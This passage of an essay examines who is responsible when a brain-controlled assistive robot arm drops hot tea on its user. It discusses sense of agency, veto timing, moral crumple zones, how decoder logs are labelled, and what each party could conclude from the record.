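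Rainey and colleagues note that criminal law often defines an act as a willed movement of the body. Read literally, this means that someone who moves only a robot never acts, which they consider absurd, so they want a broader definition. *Brain–Computer Interfaces, Completely Locked-In State in Neurodegenerative Diseases, and End-of-Life Decisions*, however, states that the law already attributes misconduct through such a device to its user. In the tea cup case, the point would matter mainly if the manufacturer argued that she had injured herself.

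Her own sense of whether she did it is also unreliable. Vlek and colleagues gave people a fake brain-computer interface (BCI) that had no effect on a virtual hand, yet the people reported a strong sense of control over the hand's gestures. Evans and colleagues found that delaying the visual feedback from users' brain signals weakened their sense of agency. In *What is it like to use a BCI?*, an interview study, users' feeling of having caused an output depended partly on whether it matched what they had in mind.

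She had nothing like a scald in mind, so she would probably feel that she hadn't done it even if she had given the command. An investigator should therefore ask what she was imagining and when, because if asked "did you do it?" she may answer based on the outcome.

### What a chance to cancel changes

A user may be able to start a movement, steer it or stop it. If the robot predicts what she wants and begins without a command, she may only be able to stop it. Some philosophers of action think this isn't enough to make the movement her act. On this view, she would at most be responsible for failing to stop it, and only if she could have.

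The trace can show whether she had a real chance to cancel. The arm displayed "release" for half a second before the gripper opened, but a decoder like GUARDIAN's may use one second of EEG. With a window that long, even if she had started imagining a cancel command as soon as "release" appeared, half of the EEG in the window would still have been from before she started.

Innovation Toronto's *Who is responsible if a brain-controlled robot drops a baby?* summarises *Help, hope, and hype* (2017), an article in *Science*. According to the summary, someone might be negligent if they used a semi-autonomous robot without a reliable override to pick up a baby, but not if they used it for less risky tasks. The article recommends an emergency stop for every semi-autonomous system. Picking up hot tea is riskier than picking up a pencil but less risky than picking up a baby. The manufacturer knows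 much better than the user how reliable the override is.

Rainey and colleagues are less confident about vetoes for movement. It isn't clear how a person could cancel an intention that the device has already decoded, and confirming each step would tire the user and rule out quick action. Having a veto can also count against the user afterwards, because the manufacturer can point out that she didn't press cancel.

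They give a further reason for leniency. Nina needs a brain-controlled wheelchair to live her life, and Rick uses one for fun. If each accidentally runs into a bystander, Rick deserves more blame, because he didn't have to take the risk. They suggest making a "reasonable adjustment" for Nina, borrowing the term from disability law. They wouldn't blame her if she saw the person but couldn't correct the chair in time, or if the chair malfunctioned, but they would if she ignored the chance of hitting someone, and possibly if controlling the chair took all her attention.

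A trace could often show a malfunction or a late attempt to steer away. It would be much worse at distinguishing a careless user from one whose attention was fully occupied by the controls, because both would send the same commands.

### The entry "user intent: release"

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how blame for an automated system's failure can land on a human operator who had little control over it. The title compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs impact to protect the driver, because the operator absorbs blame and so protects the system's reputation. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss a possible example, the 2018 accident in which an Uber car in automated mode ran over a pedestrian after its sensing system failed. They criticise the legal process for relying on a narrow notion of control, which focused attention on the operator in the car.

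The woman with the tea cup could easily become such a crumple zone. The entry "user intent: release" records the decoder's guess as a fact about her mind. "Decoded command: release, 0.84, right 53% of the time" would be fairer and only slightly longer.

Changing the label would solve only part of the problem. A reader who follows the trace back to her signal may think everything in it originated with her. The manufacturer's choices enter the trace separately, as limits, rules and software versions, and each needs its own link to the person who approved it. Without those links, the record would contain 22 channels of her brain activity but no information about who chose the value 0.75.

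Many readers would be ready to blame her. *Understanding Technology, Changing the World* reports a German survey that found strong support for holding users responsible for what they do through brain-computer interfaces. Another study by the same researchers found that users tend to deny responsibility, at least for unsuccessful or harmful actions. *Ethical aspects of brain computer interfaces* describes an earlier survey in which most researchers in the field also held the user responsible.

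That review also reports that some ethicists compare the user to a driver, a parent or a dog owner, while others treat an unintended action as a flaw in the device. The driver comparison seems poor for this arm, since no one would license a car that responded wrongly to the driver nearly half the time. The dog comparison is better suited to deciding who pays compensation than who deserves blame. *Two Problems of Moral Luck for Brain-Computer Interfaces* raises the related worry that people who depend on these devices may deserve more blame than others because of factors beyond their control.

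An experiment on shared control suggests when the shift is most likely. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) asked people to assign blame in invented cases where a human and a machine shared control of a car that killed a pedestrian. If only one had made a mistake, people blamed that one more, whether human or machine. If both had, the machine got less of the blame. The drivers weren't disabled and nobody had to decode their intentions, so the result may not apply to assistive robots. If it does, the shift is most likely when a reader thinks that the woman imagined the wrong hand and that the planner also failed to check for a table.

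On the other hand, the record may be the only thing that can clear her. Without one, everybody knows that she was controlling the arm and that it dropped the tea. The worker in the exoskeleton exercise was left in that position when the recorder lost his muscle signals. A full trace might show muscle noise, someone else's decoder, a gripper that opened without an order, or several halted readings of "rotate" just before the release. It might also reveal tampering. (Wyss Center's *Who is responsible if a brain controlled robot drops a baby* mentions "brainjacking", the malicious manipulation of brain implants.)

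Even the damaging entry helps her if someone reads it correctly. Suppose test sessions show that two thirds of the decoder's wrong "release" readings at this confidence came from imagined tongue movements, which signal "rotate". In those sessions, a "release" reading at this confidence meant "release" 53% of the time and "rotate" about 31%. Because each command came up equally often, the reading favours "release" over "rotate" by a factor of only 1.7.

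But people seldom want to drop hot tea on themselves. If she was ten times as likely to want a rotation as a release, the chance that she meant "release" rather than a rotation is about 14%. The factor of ten is invented, and it would be much too high if she thought the cup was above the table, so an investigator would have to ask her what she could see.

On balance, she is better off with the full trace than with no trace, provided it includes the probabilities of the other commands and the calibration. She could well be worse off with a short log of only the selected command than with no trace, and a manufacturer can most easily justify that kind of log as a way to save space.

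### What each party could conclude

Suppose the final record starts with the reading of 0.84, which passed every check and received no reply. The software set the goal "hand empty", and the plan had one step. The stored state was "cup above table", but the joint positions showed the gripper over her lap. The controller sent the gripper a command to open.

| Party | Could conclude | Could not conclude |
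|---|---|---|
| The woman | The arm acted on a weak reading and gave her almost no time to object | Whether something she imagined had looked like "release" |
| The care company | Whether its staff had changed a setting or skipped a test | Whether it should have let her use the arm for hot drinks |
| The manufacturer's engineer | The table position was wrong, and other arms with this software could make the same mistake | What the woman wanted |
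| The accident investigator | Which stages failed, and which changes would have prevented the scald | Who deserves blame |
| The regulator | Whether the arm behaved as its approved design said it would | Whether that design was safe enough |
| The court | How the wrong table position contributed to the injury | How much safety users are entitled to expect, or who had which duty |

Nobody listed in the table learns for certain whether she meant "rotate" or "release", but the case against the manufacturer doesn't depend much on that. If she meant "rotate", the decoder output the wrong command, and turning a full cup over her lap could have scalded her too. If she meant "release", she probably believed that the cup was above the table, which was also the robot's estimate. Either way, the arm was holding hot tea over a person without a reliable check on what was below.

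The manufacturer can still fairly reply that if the robot refused every release over her lap, it couldn't hand her a blanket, and that she may reasonably prefer some risk to an arm that keeps overruling her. A more detailed recording of her brain wouldn't help to decide how much risk the manufacturer should have left to her, because that depends on her rights and the manufacturer's duties.
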